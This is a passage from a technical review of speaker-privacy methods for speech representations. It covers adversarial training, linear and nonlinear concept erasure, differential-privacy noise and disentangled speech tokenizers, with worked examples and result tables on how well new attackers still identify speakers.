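Suppose the encoder produces one number per frame. Anna's "ee" gives 1 and her "ah" gives 3, while Ben's give −4 and 0. The adversary is a logistic regression, which can separate the speakers perfectly with a threshold of 0.5. Adversarial training then shifts Anna's numbers to −1 and 1, and Ben's to −2 and 2. The task head can now recognise the vowel from the number's sign, whereas no single threshold separated the vowels before.

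The logistic regression now achieves its lowest loss by setting its weight on the feature to zero, which gives both speakers a probability of 50% for every frame. With a weight of zero, it sends no gradient back to the encoder, so the adversary stops changing the encoder. A new classifier with a hidden layer can still identify the speaker every time by measuring each number's distance from zero, which is always 1 for Anna and 2 for Ben, even though the adversary's score suggests that the speaker information is gone.

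Van Niekerk and colleagues saw the same effect in real speech features. Removing each utterance's mean and rescaling the features stopped a linear classifier from identifying the speaker, but a small neural network still could.

A weak adversary matters less in image recognition than in privacy. According to *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, the theory behind the method requires an adversary that can represent every decision rule available to the task head. In image recognition, the developer can meet this requirement because they design both networks. In privacy, the attacker chooses the classifier and may choose one the developer never considered.

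### The first test on unseen speakers

Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, tested whether adversarial training protects people whose voices were not in the training data. They considered a speech recogniser with its encoder on the user's device and its decoder in the cloud, and asked what the encoder's output would reveal. They trained their adversary to identify 251 LibriSpeech readers. To make it strong, they trained it on the encoder's output before adversarial training began, and again after freezing the encoder.

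They used this adversary to measure closed-set accuracy on new utterances from the same 251 readers. For verification, they trained a separate speaker-recognition network on the encoder's output and tested it on 29 other readers.

| Features | Speaker named, 251 known readers | EER, 29 new readers | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spectral features | 93.1% | 5.7% | – |
| Encoder, no adversary | 46.3% | 23.1% | 10.9% |
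| Encoder, λ = 0.5 | 6.4% | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| Encoder, λ = 2 | 2.5% | 19.6% | 12.5% |
| Guessing | 0.4% | 50% | – |

Adversarial training removed nearly all the speaker information as measured by closed-set accuracy, but it also lowered the equal error rate (EER), meaning that new readers became slightly easier to recognise. The EER fell for both men and women at each step, so the drop is probably not just noise. Most of the protection came from training the encoder to transcribe speech, which had already quadrupled the EER before adversarial training.

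The two scores can diverge because they involve different attackers, speakers and tasks. The verification network was trained on about 374,000 utterances, including copies with added noise and reverberation, while the adversary was trained on 27,535. Training also rewarded the encoder only for hiding differences among its 251 training speakers. If none of them had a lisp, for example, the encoder would not be trained to remove one.

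Naming a speaker is also harder than matching two recordings of the same person. Even if a classifier never ranks the right person first, an attacker can match that person's recordings if the classifier ranks the candidates the same way for each recording.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest several causes, including an adversary that was too small, too few training speakers, a poor choice of λ, and an adversary trained to name speakers instead of comparing them. They did not test which was responsible.

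### Why a later attacker does better

A new classifier can predict the hidden attribute more accurately than the adversary, even with the same design and training data. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this with tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained an encoder to recognise positive or negative sentiment while hiding the writer's race, as inferred from language and location. The data contained equal numbers of Black and white writers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

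After 50 rounds of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary, a classifier trained on the encoder's output had reached 64.5%, so the method removed some of the information but far from all. When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the new classifier identified race 63.1% of the time.

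An attacker trained after the encoder is finished probably benefits from a fixed target, on which it can train for as long as necessary. During the encoder's own training, the encoder changes whenever the adversary learns to use a clue, so the adversary has to keep finding new ones. The new classifiers also found information about race in the encoder's training tweets, so the encoder had not simply memorised how to hide it in those tweets. Rare words may have contributed, since the encoder had few examples from which to learn to hide them.

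Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. On the sentiment task, five adversaries reduced the later attacker's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%, their best result for race, but sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 63.8%. With λ at 5, the encoder could no longer predict sentiment at all, and with ten adversaries the training failed. No setting worked best for every trait, and none removed a trait completely.

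Gradient reversal rewards the encoder for any wrong prediction by the adversary, including a confident one that consistently mistakes Anna for Ben. *SISER* (Choi, Kang and Kim, 2026) instead trains the encoder to make the adversary assign equal probabilities to all speakers. It also uses ECAPA-TDNN as the adversary because smaller classifiers may miss cues to the speaker's identity.

In their tests on ten actors, this raised emotion recognition for unseen speakers to 60.6%, compared with 57.0% for gradient reversal and 56.5% without an adversary. But they did not train a new speaker classifier on the finished features, so the results don't show how much speaker information remained. Equal probabilities don't prove privacy either, since the logistic regression in the example of Anna and Ben gave equal probabilities while the speakers were still fully identifiable.

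A frozen speaker classifier can also miss speaker information that another network detects. Talukder, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Content Leash*, trained an anonymizer to change recordings until a small, frozen speaker-recognition network no longer matched them to their speakers. That network gave the original and anonymized recordings an average similarity of −0.09, on a scale where identical voices score 1. ECAPA-TDNN still recognised the speakers with an EER of 18.4%, although it had never trained on anonymized speech. When Talukder and colleagues replaced the small network with one trained to imitate ECAPA-TDNN, the EER rose to 39.6%, but the word error rate (WER) also rose, from 8.7% to 39.5%.

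### How too much pressure destroys the words

An encoder can always hide the speaker by making the speech unintelligible. Talukder and colleagues showed this by continuing to train one anonymizer with and without penalties for straying too far from the original spectrogram. With the penalties, it reached an EER of 21.2% and a WER of 8.3%. Without them, it appeared to hide the speaker much better, with an EER of 41.6%, but its WER was 117.6% because the recogniser was inventing words from what was effectively noise.

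Gradient reversal can damage tokens in the same way. Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Features*, built an anonymizer that quantizes wav2vec 2.0 features with a single codebook and turns the tokens into robotic-sounding speech. They first trained it only to preserve the content, then added a speaker classifier that read the tokens through a gradient reversal layer. The attacker in their tests was trained on anonymized speech.

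| Codebook entries | Weight of content loss to speaker loss | EER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | No speaker loss | 11.4% | 2.6% |
| 65,536 | 40 to 1 | 13.7% | 62.5% |
| 2,048 | No speaker loss | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| 2,048 | 10 to 1 | 19.5% | 105.5% |

With the larger codebook, the adversary added about two points of EER and made most of the speech unintelligible. Stronger settings pushed the WER to about 100%. (The contest organisers later corrected their scoring software, which lowered EERs by about 2.5 points on average.)

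How far a weight of 40 to 1 favours content depends on the size of the two losses. If there are 1,000 training speakers, a classifier that gives every speaker equal probability has a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, while the content loss approaches zero as the system improves. The speaker loss also has no upper limit, so the encoder can keep lowering its total loss by making the classifier more confidently wrong, even after its output no longer carries the words. Schneider and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they tried, and suggest testing other weights and other ways of hiding the speaker.

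### How hiding one trait can expose another

Training an encoder against a classifier for one trait does not train it to hide other traits, and removing the first trait can make another easier to infer. Suppose a feature is the sum of two numbers, one for the speaker's sex (1 or −1) and one for accent (1 or −1). If all four combinations are equally common, the feature is 2 for a quarter of speakers, −2 for another quarter and 0 for the rest. An attacker can infer the accent with certainty from 2 or −2 but has to guess at 0, so they are right 75% of the time. If training removes the number for sex, the feature equals the number for accent and the attacker is always right.

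Even an adversary for each trait may not remove those traits from speaker embeddings. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) used separate adversaries against gender, age group and accent, then trained new classifiers on the finished embeddings. At the highest λ, a small neural network classified gender with 70.0% accuracy, down from 91.0% without adversaries. Its accuracy rose from 44.8% to 47.3% for age group and from 30.3% to 41.1% for accent.

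The rise for accent is weak evidence that the training made accent easier to infer. The accuracy was about 41% at every value of λ, so the classifier may have favoured the most common accents. But the adversaries did not make age or accent harder to infer. They also made the embeddings much worse at recognising speakers, their main purpose, with the EER rising from 23.8% at the lowest λ to 40.1% at the highest.

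### Recent encoders tested with new attackers

Adversarial training works better when the task doesn't depend on the information the adversary penalises. Everson and Ostendorf (2026), in *Privacy-preserving Prosody Representation Learning*, trained an encoder to represent the melody and rhythm of speech. Their 11,000 hours of recordings had no speaker labels, so they sorted the recordings into 1,000 groups of similar voices and trained the adversary to predict each recording's group. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to identify the speakers in VoxCeleb1, a separate collection of celebrity recordings.

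The new classifier was right 41% of the time without adversarial training and 22% with it. HuBERT features gave 64%. Everson and Ostendorf also subtracted each speaker's average pitch from the values the encoder learned to predict. This made little difference by itself (42%), but with adversarial training it lowered accuracy to 14%.

With the adversary alone, the score for detecting phrase boundaries fell from 0.82 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. It returned to 0.82 when Everson and Ostendorf also removed average pitch, likely because the encoder no longer had to predict a quantity that the adversary penalized it for revealing.

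These results show that protection can carry over to another collection of speakers. But 14% is still well over a hundred times the chance rate when choosing among more than a thousand celebrities. Everson and Ostendorf warn that an attacker with more speech from each person might do better.

In *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give every recording the same new voice, as if passing all speakers through one pinhole, and don't use a speaker classifier. If recordings of the same person still resemble each other more than recordings of different people do, information about the original speaker must have leaked through the content or prosody features.

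They measure this with a frozen ECAPA-TDNN, which computes an embedding for each anonymized recording. The loss compares how far apart the speakers' averages lie with how widely each speaker's own recordings vary:

$$L_{\text{pinhole}}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(W^\top R_b W)}{\operatorname{tr}(W^\top R_w W)}$$

R_b is the scatter between speakers, R_w is the scatter within speakers, and W selects the directions in which the speakers are easiest to separate. Suppose, in one dimension, that Anna's recordings give 1 and 3 and Ben's give 5 and 7. Their averages are 2 and 6 and the overall average is 4, so R_b is 16, R_w is 4, and the loss is 16/4 = 4. If training moves Anna's recordings to 2 and 4 and Ben's to 3 and 5, the loss falls to 1/4.

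This loss compares recordings directly, as verification does, so it requires labels showing which recordings share a speaker but not a fixed list of names. Srivastava and colleagues had proposed a similar approach as a next step. Liu and colleagues used the loss to adjust three existing anonymizers and kept the original training losses to preserve the speech.

They then trained new ECAPA-TDNN networks to identify the original speaker from one kind of feature at a time. The first system in the table replaces the speaker embedding but does nothing else to remove the voice. The second quantizes its content features, and the third also replaces raw pitch with learned prosody features.

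| Features given to the probe | Speaker named, before | Speaker named, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram of the original speech | 94.3% | – |
| Pitch of the original speech | 78.7% | – |
| Content, first system | 84.7% | 44.4% |
| Content, second system | 16.5% | 3.6% |
| Content, third system | 16.7% | 3.4% |
| Learned prosody, third system | 36.9% | 9.3% |

The loss reduced leakage from every set of features it could change. But the first two systems still feed raw pitch to the synthesiser, and pitch alone identified the speaker 78.7% of the time. The probes also had the same design as the frozen judge, so a different network might detect speaker information that both missed. The probes trained on one part of LibriTTS and identified speakers in others, but each part normally has different readers, so it is unclear how the test worked.

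Against an attacker trained on anonymized speech, the average EER with one shared voice rose from 5.7% to 21.7% for the first system and from 30.8% to 45.5% for the second. The WER changed by less than 0.2 points. This is a much better tradeoff between privacy and recognition accuracy than Schneider and colleagues achieved with gradient reversal, although the starting systems were different.

The highest EERs, up to 50.8%, probably overstate the protection because the anonymized speech keeps nearly all the words. Franzreb and colleagues reached an EER of 34.8% on LibriSpeech from the words alone.

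Gradient reversal can also strengthen the attack. *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* adds a classifier that identifies the anonymizer's new voice, and reverses the classifier's gradient to keep the attacker's network from learning that voice. Most versions tested in the pinhole study assign a new voice to every utterance, but Liu and colleagues did not test them against such an attacker.

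## Removing speaker directions and adding noise

Adversarial training changes the encoder. A developer who already has a model such as WavLM can instead keep the model unchanged and alter the features it produces. The developer can identify the part of each feature vector that depends on the speaker and subtract it, or add random noise to the features. Noise can limit what any attacker learns, including one the developer did not anticipate.

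### Projecting out a speaker direction

Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, averaged all the feature vectors of each speaker and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these averages differ most. If v is such a direction, written as a vector of length 1, they remove it by subtracting each feature vector's component along v:

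$$z'=z-(z^\top v)\,v$$

Suppose each feature vector has two numbers, as in the table below. Anna's average is (6, 8) and Ben's is (3, 4). The difference is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives the speaker direction v = (0.6, 0.8). Anna's "ee" is (2, 11), so its component along v is 2 × 0.6 + 11 × 0.8 = 10. Subtracting 10v, or (6, 8), leaves (−4, 3).

| Sound | Before | Component along v | After |
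|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, "ee" | (2, 11) | 10 | (−4, 3) |
| Anna, "ah" | (10, 5) | 10 | (4, −3) |
| Ben, "ee" | (−5, 10) | 5 | (−8, 6) |
| Ben, "ah" | (11, −2) | 5 | (8, −6) |

Before the projection, a linear classifier can separate the speakers by the component along v. Afterwards, both speakers average (0, 0) and no straight line separates them, while the sign of the first number still gives the vowel. But a nonlinear classifier can still separate the speakers by distance from (0, 0), which is always 5 for Anna and 10 for Ben. Real voices could differ in this way if one person pronounces vowels more distinctly than another.

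An attacker who knows the vowel doesn't need a nonlinear classifier, because a straight line separates Anna's "ee" at (−4, 3) from Ben's at (−8, 6). *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) checks for this kind of leak by training a separate linear probe within each class of the main task, and finds that features with low linear leakage overall can still leak within the classes. This matters for speech because an attacker can usually recognise the sounds first.

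The most widely used form of linear removal is least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), which applies it to gender in speech recognisers, gives the formula, written here with P for the projection:

$$f(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

W rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions correlated with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The edited features have the same average in every class and differ as little as possible from the originals. A linear classifier trained on the edited features can then do no better than one that always gives the same answer.

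This guarantee does not cover other classifiers. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a probe identified a hidden attribute in text embeddings 88.0% of the time before LEACE and 84.5% afterwards, where guessing gives 50%. Nonlinear erasure can do much better. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests such a method by training three kinds of classifier from scratch on the erased features. When predicting gender from short biographies, all three had an accuracy within about three percentage points of always guessing the more common gender. But gender had only two values there, both present in the training data, whereas a speaker-removal method has to work on speakers who are not in its training data.

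### Erasing speakers who were not in the training data

Linear erasure works much less well on new speakers. Liu, Tang and Goldwater trained linear classifiers that identified 40 speakers from single frames of the original features with 99.6% accuracy. Removing the directions in which those 40 speakers differed lowered accuracy to 17.7%, but removing directions found from 251 other speakers lowered it only to 34.5%.

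Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, found a larger gap with LEACE on HuBERT's eleventh layer. When they fitted LEACE to the 40 speakers in the test, a new linear probe did no better than chance (2.7%). When they fitted it to 40 other people, the probe identified the speaker correctly in more than half of the frames. They then fitted it to 1,172 other people and removed more of the 768 available directions.

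| Speakers used to fit LEACE | Directions removed | Speaker named | Phone errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.9% | 12.2% |
| 40 others | 40 | 54.4% | 12.5% |
| 1,172 others | 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 1,172 others | 200 | 15.4% | 13.2% |
| 1,172 others | 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 1,172 others | 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% |

Forty speakers differ from each other in at most 39 independent directions, and a new speaker may differ from them in other directions. Erasing more directions, found from more speakers, works better on new voices, but the last few hundred directions also contain much of the information about the sounds. Removing 200 is a fairly good compromise in this test, although the probe was linear and used only one frame at a time. An attacker with a whole recording could combine hundreds of frames.

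Erasing identity can also erase information a user wants to keep. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) applies LEACE to features computed from brain recordings. It points out that removing a person's identity also removes any label that never changes for that person, such as a diagnosis. The same would apply to linearly encoded information about a speaker's accent or speech disorder.

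### Eta-WavLM

Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025), in *Eta-WavLM*, use a speaker embedding to predict the speaker's contribution to the features and subtract the prediction. They assume that each WavLM vector s is a linear function of the speaker embedding d plus a remainder η, which they treat as independent of the speaker:

$$s=A^\top d+b+\eta$$

To find A and b, they took 100 frames from every utterance in LibriSpeech's training set. Let S be the matrix with one WavLM vector per row, and D the matrix with the matching speaker embedding in each row, followed by a 1. Least squares then gives A and b together as

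$$\begin{bmatrix}A\\ b^\top\end{bmatrix}=(D^\top D)^{-1}D^\top S$$

For a new recording, the system computes one speaker embedding and subtracts the same vector from every frame:

$$\eta_t=s_t-(A^\top d+b)$$

In the example of Anna and Ben, the best linear prediction for each speaker is that speaker's average. Subtracting (6, 8) from Anna's vectors and (3, 4) from Ben's gives the same four points as the projection, so the same nonlinear attack works.

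Ruggiero and colleagues tested the features from WavLM-Large's fifteenth layer on ten new speakers. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to identify the speaker from each version of the features. Its accuracy was 82.3% with the original features and 55.7% with Eta-WavLM, where chance is about 10%. They acknowledge that traces of identity remain.

How much speaker information remains depends on the speaker embedding, because the method can only subtract what the embedding predicts. The best result came from ECAPA-TDNN embeddings reduced from 192 to 128 dimensions. With two other speaker encoders, the classifier was, in the best case, still right about 66% of the time.

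The classifier was also a weak attacker. It scored 82.3% on unaltered features with ten speakers, while the classifiers in *Where Does Timbre Hide?* did much better with 20. Eta-WavLM shifts all the frames of a recording by the same amount, which a stronger attacker can exploit. The shift leaves the differences between frames unchanged, so subtracting each recording's mean gives identical results for WavLM and Eta-WavLM. A small neural network can still identify most speakers after this step, as van Niekerk and colleagues found with another model.

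Eta-WavLM works well for voice conversion, which Ruggiero and colleagues designed it for. They trained synthesizers for two target voices and converted 60 utterances by 20 speakers into each. For the first voice, using Eta-WavLM instead of WavLM lowered the word error rate (WER) from 4.6% to 3.8% and similarity to the original speaker from 52.8 to 47.6 (100 is a perfect match). Listeners' average rating rose from 3.84 to 4.00 out of 5. The second voice gave similar improvements. These results show that the converted speech sounds more like the target, but the similarity scores come from a ready-made speaker-recognition model rather than an informed attacker.

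### Suppressing the units that identify the speaker

Instead of subtracting a direction, a developer can look for individual numbers in the feature vector that reveal the speaker. Li, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Models via Interpretability*, do this with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a classifier's decision. They average a recording's HuBERT features over time, attach an ECAPA-TDNN speaker embedding, and train a classifier to name one of 40 speakers from the combined list of numbers. Their "residual" is the share of the SHAP values φ that falls on the HuBERT features:

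$$R=\frac{\sum_{\text{HuBERT}}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{\text{HuBERT}}|\phi_i|+\sum_{\text{embedding}}|\phi_j|}$$

The residual was 18.82% for layer 21 of HuBERT-Large. Li and colleagues then added random noise to the features, with more noise for numbers with more extreme SHAP values. The strongest setting lowered the residual to 0.00% and raised the WER only from 2.11% to 2.30%. A milder setting gave a residual of 2.21% and a WER of 2.16%.

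The residual can be zero even when the HuBERT features still identify the speaker. The classifier also receives a speaker embedding, which is enough to identify the speaker, so it does not need the same information from the features. The residual could be zero even if the features contained an exact copy of the embedding.

Another result in the same study shows that the residual is a poor measure of privacy. Li and colleagues also shrank the ten most revealing of the 1,024 numbers. Multiplying them by 0.99 lowered the residual to 4.65%, while multiplying them by 0.58 lowered it only to 10.07%. The first change removes no information, because anyone can undo it by dividing by 0.99.

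Li and colleagues do not report the obvious test of training a new speaker classifier on the filtered features alone. Such a classifier might recover much of the speaker information. Their method adds the same noise to every frame of a recording, so subtracting the recording's mean removes the noise completely.

Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, looked for speaker information in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each frame separately through 3,072 internal units. They grouped frames by sound and recordings by voice, then looked for units that were often among the most active 1% for one group but not for others. The recordings fell into two voice groups, one mostly men and the other mostly women.

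To test whether these units mattered, Lin and colleagues deleted about 70% of the units in the MelHuBERT model. Speaker identification accuracy fell from 64.0% to 54.1% when they deleted the units with the smallest weights, but only to 63.0% when they kept the units they had found. In another test, accuracy fell more when they stopped protecting the sound-related units than when they stopped protecting the voice-related ones. This suggests that deleting everything that helps to identify a speaker would also damage information about speech sounds.

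*Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) erased the units associated with one sex, which made speakers of that sex much harder to identify but had little effect on identifying speakers of the other. The paper leaves erasing an individual speaker to future work.

### Local differential privacy and the Laplace mechanism

All these methods rely on finding the speaker information first. Local differential privacy makes no attempt to find it. Each person's device randomises the data before releasing it, and the definition limits how much any change in the input can affect the output. A randomised procedure M satisfies it with budget ε if, for every two inputs x and x′ and every set of outputs O,

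$$\Pr[M(x)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in O]$$

If ε is 0, the output has the same distribution whatever the input. If ε is 1, no output can be more than 2.72 times as likely for Anna's recording as for Ben's. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, so the guarantee is very weak.

The definition also bounds the equal error rate (EER). At an error rate of E, an attacker accepts recordings of the right person with probability 1 − E and recordings of someone else with probability E. The first can be at most e^ε times the second, so

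$$1-E\le e^{\varepsilon}E\quad\Longrightarrow\quad E\ge\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

A budget of 0.1 therefore guarantees an EER of at least 47.5%, a budget of 1 at least 26.9%, and a budget of 5 only 0.7%.

The Laplace mechanism achieves this for a vector of numbers in three steps:

1. Clip the vector by shrinking it, if necessary, until the absolute values of its entries add up to at most C.
2. Work out the sensitivity Δ, the largest possible distance between two clipped vectors, which is 2C when distance means the sum of the absolute differences.
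3. Add independent random noise to each entry, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε.

The Laplace density peaks sharply at zero and falls off as exp(−|n|/b). Suppose the feature is a single number clipped to between −1 and 1, so Δ is 2. With ε = 1, the scale b is also 2, and the typical noise is as large as the feature's range. If Anna's value is 0.8 and Ben's is −0.6, Anna's is exp((2.1 − 0.7)/2) ≈ 2.0 times as likely as Ben's to produce an output of 1.5. The ratio can never exceed exp(Δ/b) = e^ε, because moving the input by Δ changes its distance from the output by at most Δ.

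Further processing cannot weaken the guarantee, so it still holds after a synthesizer turns the noisy features into speech. But it covers only what the device releases with the noise applied. Tura-Vecino and colleagues add Laplace noise when training their codec but not when using it, so the resulting tokens have no such guarantee.

### Noise added to every frame

A recording contains many frames, and each one gives the attacker another look at the same voice. If the device adds independent noise to each of K frames with a budget of ε, the probability ratios multiply:

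$$\underbrace{e^{\varepsilon}\times e^{\varepsilon}\times\dots\times e^{\varepsilon}}_{K\text{ frames}}=e^{K\varepsilon}$$

The budget for the recording is therefore Kε. An attacker can exploit this by averaging the frames, which cancels much of the noise but leaves the speaker's constant contribution.

In *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization*, Shamsabadi, Vauquier and colleagues (2022) built the first full speech anonymizer based on these definitions. Their system takes phonetic features from inside a speech recogniser, extracts pitch, combines both with a randomly chosen public speaker embedding, and synthesizes new speech. The right speaker out of 921 could be identified 96.8% of the time from the phonetic features and 38% of the time from pitch alone. Simply adding noise to either one destroyed the content, so they added it inside the networks during training, which taught the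 networks to preserve the words or the overall melody despite the noise. With ε = 1, the identification rates fell to about 14% and 5%.

They then tested the synthesized speech against an informed attacker. They applied one budget to each frame of phonetic features and the same budget to the whole pitch sequence. The third column of the table gives the sum of these budgets for an utterance of 743 frames, the average length in one of their LibriSpeech subsets.

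| Phonetic features, ε per frame | Pitch, ε per utterance | Total ε | Measured EER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 14.6% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 100 | 74,400 | 24.2% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 7,440 | 27.7% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 744 | 30.0% | 7.8% |

The noise doubled the attacker's EER and modestly increased word errors. But a total budget of 744 guarantees only a minimum EER of practically zero, so a better attacker might achieve an EER below the 30% measured for this one. To guarantee an EER of 40%, the total budget would have to be about 0.4, or 0.0005 per frame. Shamsabadi and colleagues could not get the phonetic network to train properly with less than 0.5 per frame. They suggest tighter ways of adding up the budgets, including one in which the total grows with the square root of K but the guarantee has a small probability of failing.

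The system also releases some information without noise. It removes frames with no pitch, such as silences and the sound "p", and later puts them back in their original positions. Shamsabadi and colleagues reason that a pitch of zero is the same for everyone. But the positions of these frames preserve part of the speaker's timing, which Tomashenko and colleagues later used to recognise people. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that speaking rate may leak some identity.

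### Noise added once to the speaker embedding

Adding noise only to the speaker embedding avoids the multiplication by K, because an utterance has just one such embedding. Ngong, D'Iorio and colleagues (2026) do this in *DP-VOXLET* and leave the content features unchanged. Their proof therefore has to assume that the content reveals nothing about the speaker, which they say is impossible to prove.

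The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation U/μ, where U is the maximum length of an embedding and a smaller μ means stronger privacy. If two embeddings are at most U apart, any attacker's EER is at least Φ(−μ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. However, two embeddings of length U that point in opposite directions are 2U apart, so the bound for the algorithm as published should be Φ(−μ), which is lower. The table gives both bounds and the EER of an attacker trained on anonymized LibriSpeech.

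| μ | Bound if embeddings are U apart | Bound if they are 2U apart | Measured EER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 34.0% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 37.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 30.9% | 36.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 46.0% | 42.1% | 39.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 48.0% | 46.0% | 41.2% | 3.4% |

With the two smallest values of μ, the attacker did better than either bound should allow, probably by using the content features, which carry the words, the timing and perhaps traces of the voice. Franzreb and colleagues reached a lower EER on LibriSpeech using the words alone, so even the measured 41.2% probably overstates the protection.

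Ngong and colleagues also report that their system clearly outperforms that of Shamsabadi and colleagues, whose highest EER they give as less than 20%. Shamsabadi and colleagues' own paper reports 30.0%. The newer system still performs better than that, but by a smaller margin, and the two studies used different attackers.

*Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* goes further and gives the synthesizer only a transcript and a protected speaker embedding. This removes the original timing as well, so the words are the only part of the recording left unprotected. But noise works badly even on a single embedding, because the embedding has 2,048 numbers. With the version of Laplace noise described in the paper, the average length of the noise vector is

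$$\frac{2048\times\Delta}{\varepsilon}=\frac{2048\times 37}{\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 1, the noise is more than 4,000 times as long as the longest embedding the system allows. In the experiments, the amount of noise affected the EER only at budgets above about 2,600. With smaller budgets, the synthesizer often produced generic speech that ran far too long. The researchers suspect that the EER was high because of this failure, not because the voice was well hidden.

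They got better results by replacing the embedding with that of a real person from a public pool of 527 donors. The system picks donor j with a probability that depends on the cosine similarity s_j between the donor's embedding and the speaker's:

$$\Pr[j]\propto e^{\varepsilon s_j/4}$$

The synthesizer always receives a realistic voice. The EER stayed near 50% up to a budget of about 100. With larger budgets, the same few donors kept appearing for a given speaker, and the EER fell to about 26% in the hardest test. Choosing a donor once per speaker and reusing that voice kept the EER near 50% at every budget. But reusing the voice makes a speaker's recordings easier to link, so a name mentioned in one could identify the speaker in the rest.

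A privacy budget of ε = 100 guarantees almost nothing, so the good results again come from tests against particular attackers. None of these attackers trained on anonymized speech or used the transcripts. At ε = 0, the system would pick donors at random and the new voice would reveal nothing about the speaker. A larger budget is useful only if the new voice is meant to resemble the original.

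## Separate token streams for content and speaker

Erasure and noise alter features in which the encoder has already mixed the speaker's voice with the words. A tokenizer can instead learn to put the voice and the words into separate streams, so that a sender can transmit only the words.

The simplest way to encourage this split is to give the decoder a separate description of the voice. Repeating the voice in the content tokens then does little for the reconstruction and uses up bits needed for the words. *Kanade* (Huang, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) relies on this effect alone. Its tokenizer computes one vector for the whole utterance and 12.5 or 25 content tokens per second. The vector suits features that stay constant, such as the voice and the microphone, while the words have to go into the tokens. But identifying a speaker takes so few bits that some voice information may remain in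 the tokens even when bits are scarce. Many developers therefore add training losses that reward or penalise particular information in each stream.

### Copying a speech model into the first codebook

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SpeechTokenizer*, started from an RVQ codec with eight codebooks. They added a loss that makes the first codebook's output resemble HuBERT's features, a technique called distillation:

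$$L_{\text{distill}}=-\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\log\sigma\bigl(\cos(a_d,s_d)\bigr)$$

Here s_d is the list of values of HuBERT's d-th feature over a three-second clip, and a_d is the matching list computed from the first codebook. The logistic function σ rises with its input, so the loss falls as the two lists become more alike. The other seven codebooks quantize the remainder, which should include most of the voice.

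Speech decoded from the first codebook alone had an average similarity of 0.74 to the original speaker, compared with 0.97 for all eight codebooks and 0.92 for EnCodec's first codebook. Zhang and colleagues then combined the first codebook from one person's recording with later codebooks from another's. When only the second codebook came from the other person, the similarity to that person was 0.72 and the word error rate (WER) was 2.6%. When codebooks two to eight did, the similarity rose to 0.82, but the WER rose to 35.4%. The later codebooks may have brought in the other person's words. They also contain corrections to a different first token, so the decoder may have received a combination that made no sense.

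The distillation loss doesn't penalise speaker information, so the first codebook can inherit whatever speaker information HuBERT keeps. Wagner and colleagues trained a classifier on the HuBERT layer most often used for distillation, and it identified speakers with 93.1% accuracy. Their method, PINT, retrains HuBERT on recordings of different people reading the same sentence. One loss makes the feature sequences of these recordings more similar, and a later training stage teaches the model to give them the same tokens. Another loss trains the features to predict the phonemes, so the model can't make the recordings match by discarding all information.

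Speaker accuracy fell to 1.2%, and a recogniser trained on the tokens had a WER of 12.1%, compared with 21.4% for HuBERT tokens. The 1.2% is close to chance for the roughly 108 speakers in the collection. But the test is described as covering only speakers held out from training, about a tenth of the total, for whom chance would be around 9%, so it is unclear what the 1.2% should be compared with. The training also removed much of the expression, and emotion recognition accuracy fell from 55.4% to 32.1%.

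### Labels and penalties for each stream

FACodec, which Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *NaturalSpeech 3*, produces six tokens every 12.5 milliseconds: two for content, one for prosody and three for the remaining acoustic detail. A separate network computes one vector for the speaker's voice.

Training uses labels to control what each stream keeps. The content tokens have to predict the phonemes, the prosody token has to predict the pitch relative to the speaker's usual range, and the voice vector has to predict the speaker. Gradient reversal penalises information that belongs in another stream, such as pitch in the content tokens or phonemes in the prosody token. Each stream also passes through a bottleneck of eight numbers before quantization. Training sometimes removes the detail tokens, so the decoder has to learn to get the content, prosody and voice from the other streams.

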